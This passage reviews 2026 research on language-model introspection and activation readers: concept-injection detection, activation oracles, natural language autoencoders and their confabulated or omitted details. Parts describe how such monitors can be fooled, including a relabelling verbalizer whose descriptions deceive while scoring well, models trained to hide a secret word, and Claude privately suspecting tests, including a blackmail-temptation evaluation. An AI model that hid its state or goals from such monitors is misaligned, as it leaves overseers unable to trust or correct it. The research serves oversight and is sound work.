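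A low false-alarm rate can also come from a strong default of "No". Gemma's default prevents false alarms but also hides real detections. Removing the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The slope therefore grew from about 0.11 to 0.57, even though the false-alarm rate alone would favor the original model.

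### Is it only anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models detect injections accurately but question what this shows. A model might represent its own state and report on it, or it might merely react to an irregularity and describe the reaction as an injected thought. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input. If so, the reports are sensitive to injections but not selective for them, because manipulating the input can also trigger them.

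Zou and colleagues reply in part that detecting an internal anomaly counts as a form of introspection, as long as the report meets Lindsey's requirements. Lindsey also suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

If the models reacted to any irregularity, they should also react to strange text. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the concept word or a random word, without an injection, and the models named its position in only 1% to 11% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald also found no false alarms when they replaced "Ok." with an unexplained "Bread." These results suggest that unusual text alone is not enough to trigger a report, at least in these prompts.

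Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models named a position no more often than they did without an injection. Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none. The researchers conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not just to the presence of an injection.

But comparing these figures with 10% is misleading, because the models rarely named any position. When they did, Qwen was right 25% of the time and Llama 27%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The answers of two of the three models therefore seem to contain some information about the location of random vectors. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 also detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than concept vectors needed to be.

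A detector that responds more to some changes in a model's activations than to others would be enough to ground the model's claim that something unusual has happened. It would not identify the planted concept, so a model that also says the thought is about an apple would need another source for that detail.

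## Descriptions of activations written by other models

In the concept-injection experiments, models reported on their own activations. Researchers can also train a second model, called an *activation reader*, to describe those activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions are hard to check because usually nobody knows what an activation contains.

### How activation readers work

An *activation oracle* answers questions about a model's activations, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the usual design, which comes from Karvonen and colleagues. The oracle and the model under study are copies of one chat model that differ only in a small set of added weights. While the model under study processes a prompt, software records its activations at one layer, in this paper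 for the last ten tokens.

The oracle receives a different prompt, with ten placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the software scales a recorded activation to the magnitude of the oracle's own activation and adds the two. The oracle then answers the question without seeing the original text. It learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers.

A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual score is

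variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

Reconstructions are scored on a scale where always guessing the average activation gets 0 and a perfect reconstruction gets 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before this training, both copies of the model are trained on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. Without this earlier stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.

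### A false description can give a good reconstruction

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "king" and "farmer" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the description of a text about a king will think the text is about a farmer. The proof covers any such consistent relabelling. In practice, higher scores could still go with truer descriptions.

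In one experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers trained one autoencoder for a small Qwen model in the normal way and another that started from deliberately false descriptions. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but a judge model rated only 7.6% of the first's claims and 0.7% of the second's as plausible.

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help tell a true statement from a nearly true one. A model wrote a true statement about a conversation, then up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. A judge model read the autoencoder's description of an activation from that conversation and chose the statement that best fitted it. Because odd wording can reveal which versions are false, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from an unrelated conversation.

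For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.563 with the unrelated description and 0.615 with the right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The right description closed 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B it closed 26%, while reading the conversation itself closed almost all of the gap. The judge did much better when the false statements came from other conversations, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. The descriptions contained enough information to recognise a conversation but little that would help verify its details.

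### Right theme, wrong details

Anthropic's larger autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes the same kind of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description, compare them with the text and sort them by how specific they were. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about other details.

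Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage did not mention. The theme was probably grounded in the activation, and the title confabulated from the verbalizer's knowledge of Korean history.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved and the descriptions became somewhat more informative. On one classification test, accuracy using the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. The flat rate of false claims is surprising because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, so training should have favoured true claims to some extent. This difference in harm was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

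### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether stable claims are more trustworthy. They ran the autoencoder on each of the last ten tokens of a text, which gave ten descriptions. They then counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

This is direct evidence that stability can be a sign of grounding, but a recurring claim may still be false. If 24% of detailed claims are true, and true ones recur twice as often as false ones, a recurring claim has only a 39% chance of being true. True claims would have to recur 3.2 times as often as false ones for that chance to reach 50%.

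Some of the effect may come from the difference between themes and details. A passage's theme stays the same over ten tokens, so claims about it should recur often, and they are also more often true than claims about details. The table combines the accuracy figures above with invented recurrence rates, which are set equal for true and false claims of the same kind.

| | Claims | Claims that recur | True, if recurring | True, if not recurring |
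|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 100 | 80 | 64% | 64% |
| Details | 100 | 20 | 24% | 24% |
| All claims | 200 | 100 | 56% | 32% |

Recurrence doesn't help predict whether any given theme or detail is true, but when all claims are pooled, those that recur seem much more likely to be true. Comparing details only with other details would remove this problem.

Neighbouring descriptions can also share an error. The model's activation at each token draws on the same earlier text, so the last ten activations have a lot in common. The same verbalizer also writes all ten descriptions. If it associates Korean royal history with a famous chronicle, it may name that chronicle at every token, much as GPT-4 kept giving the same authors for its invented book. Ten matching descriptions are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test how often neighbouring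 descriptions share errors for these reasons.

To test whether a detail in the verbalizer's description comes from the activations or from the theme of the passage, one could change the detail in the text and see whether the claim changes. One could also compare the verbalizer's claims at tokens before and after the detail first appears. A language model processes text in order, so its activations cannot contain a name from later in the passage unless the model has predicted it. If the verbalizer gives the name equally often before and after it appears, it is probably inferring the name from the theme.

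The checks also relied on Haiku 4.5, which sometimes misjudged claims, and they covered only claims about the text. Recurrence may be a worse guide to claims about what the model plans or believes.

### Five measures of an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether anything about an oracle's answer shows that it is right. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it, so the oracle had to get the word from the activations. They tested each method on four oracles, with 6,000 samples per oracle from 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three questions.

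They compared five measures of confidence:

- *Candidate scoring* calculates how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 possible words and picks the highest.
- *Agreement* is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.
- *Answer probability* is the probability of the tokens in a single answer.
- *Label probability* is the probability that the oracle would describe its confidence as "very high", out of five fixed labels.
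- *Written confidence* is a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes.

The table gives the range across the four oracles, with agreement measured at temperature 1. The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Measure | Answers correct | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
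| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 |
| Label probability | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 7–43 |
| Written confidence | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |

The written number was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

Agreement among the answers was informative, but how closely it matched the probability of a correct answer depended on the temperature. For Gemma-2-9B, the calibration gap was 61 points at temperature 0.3 and 5 points at 1.5, although accuracy was about 22% at both. Lowering the temperature made the answers agree more without making them more accurate. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable temperature.

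Candidate scoring did better partly because it ruled out generic answers. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were words such as "secret" or "password", which were often copied from the question and were not among the 20 candidates. In 44% to 64% of samples, none of the 20 repeated answers contained the right word. Candidate scoring still found it in about a quarter of those cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Repeated answers can therefore all miss information that the oracle has detected.

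Candidate scoring needs a list that includes the right answer, which someone looking for a model's hidden goal will rarely have. Agreement and answer probability need no list, and both ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance on all four oracles, so they can help decide which answers to investigate first.

### Facts that readers consistently leave out

Training can also teach an oracle to miss a particular fact. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf", although it might have been expected to become especially good at it.

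The effect was largest for models that gave hints and had trained only on the hiding task. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word did so 35% of the time. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

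The information seems to have reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own activations identified the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, although the probe may partly have detected which copy of Qwen the activations came from. Removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 also made the hidden word more probable again.

The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word's trace because the trace was present in all of the oracle's training activations and so never helped to tell one example from another. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation. They used only one base model, and the effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word. Those models were also harder for all the oracles to read.

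Autoencoders can also omit information consistently. In another experiment, Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions for Qwen and Gemma. A probe on the models' activations could partly distinguish answers caused by a hint from other answers, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87. Yet none of the autoencoders' 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Denamganaï took each description from a single token position, so descriptions at other tokens might have mentioned one.

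### Fewer invented names

Another approach is to change the reader so that it invents less. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the reader tries to write out the original text without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions using only what the reader wrote. The researchers also sampled eight attempts at each text and trained the reader to prefer the better ones. They scored each attempt on its general meaning (35%), its details (35%) and whether its names and numbers matched the original (30%).

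One test of the method used activations from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each including the patient's name. UAV and LatentQA are other activation readers trained to answer questions directly.

| Reader | Gave the correct name | Invented a name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% |
| UAV | 8% | 87% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% |
| New method, before preference training | 0% | 6% |
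| New method, after preference training | 3% | 10% |

The new method invents far fewer names, mainly because it rarely gives one. After preference training, the names it does give are right about 3 times in 13, compared with at most 1 in 11 for the other readers.

The rate of invention was already 6% before preference training, so that training did not cause the improvement. The separate answering step is a more likely cause. If the reconstructed text contains no name, the answering model can leave the question open, whereas a reader asked directly for a name nearly always supplies one.

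Preference training helped with general meaning. The method's success rate at identifying the patient's main complaint rose from 38% to 51% of summaries. But its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as the answering model scored with no text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training scores rarely rewarded such facts.

### Checks that need no answer key

Even when nobody knows what an activation contains, researchers can change something that should affect the activation and see whether the description changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test.

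This method flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding work and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within noise. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the rate.

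The comparison with real work is the weakest of these checks, because the verbalizer's descriptions might reflect the format of a benchmark whether or not the model represents the conversation as a test. Steering is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activations, but the steering vector might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that the current conversation is a test.

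A description that doesn't mention suspicion is poor evidence that the model has none. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the descriptions mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention it.

Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the edit predicts a change in behaviour. In one case, the user asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention any particular number, so it can't have worked simply by making that number more likely.

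Sometimes a description leads researchers to evidence they can check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the correct language well before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages. A single default answer could not have matched all five. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and the researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.
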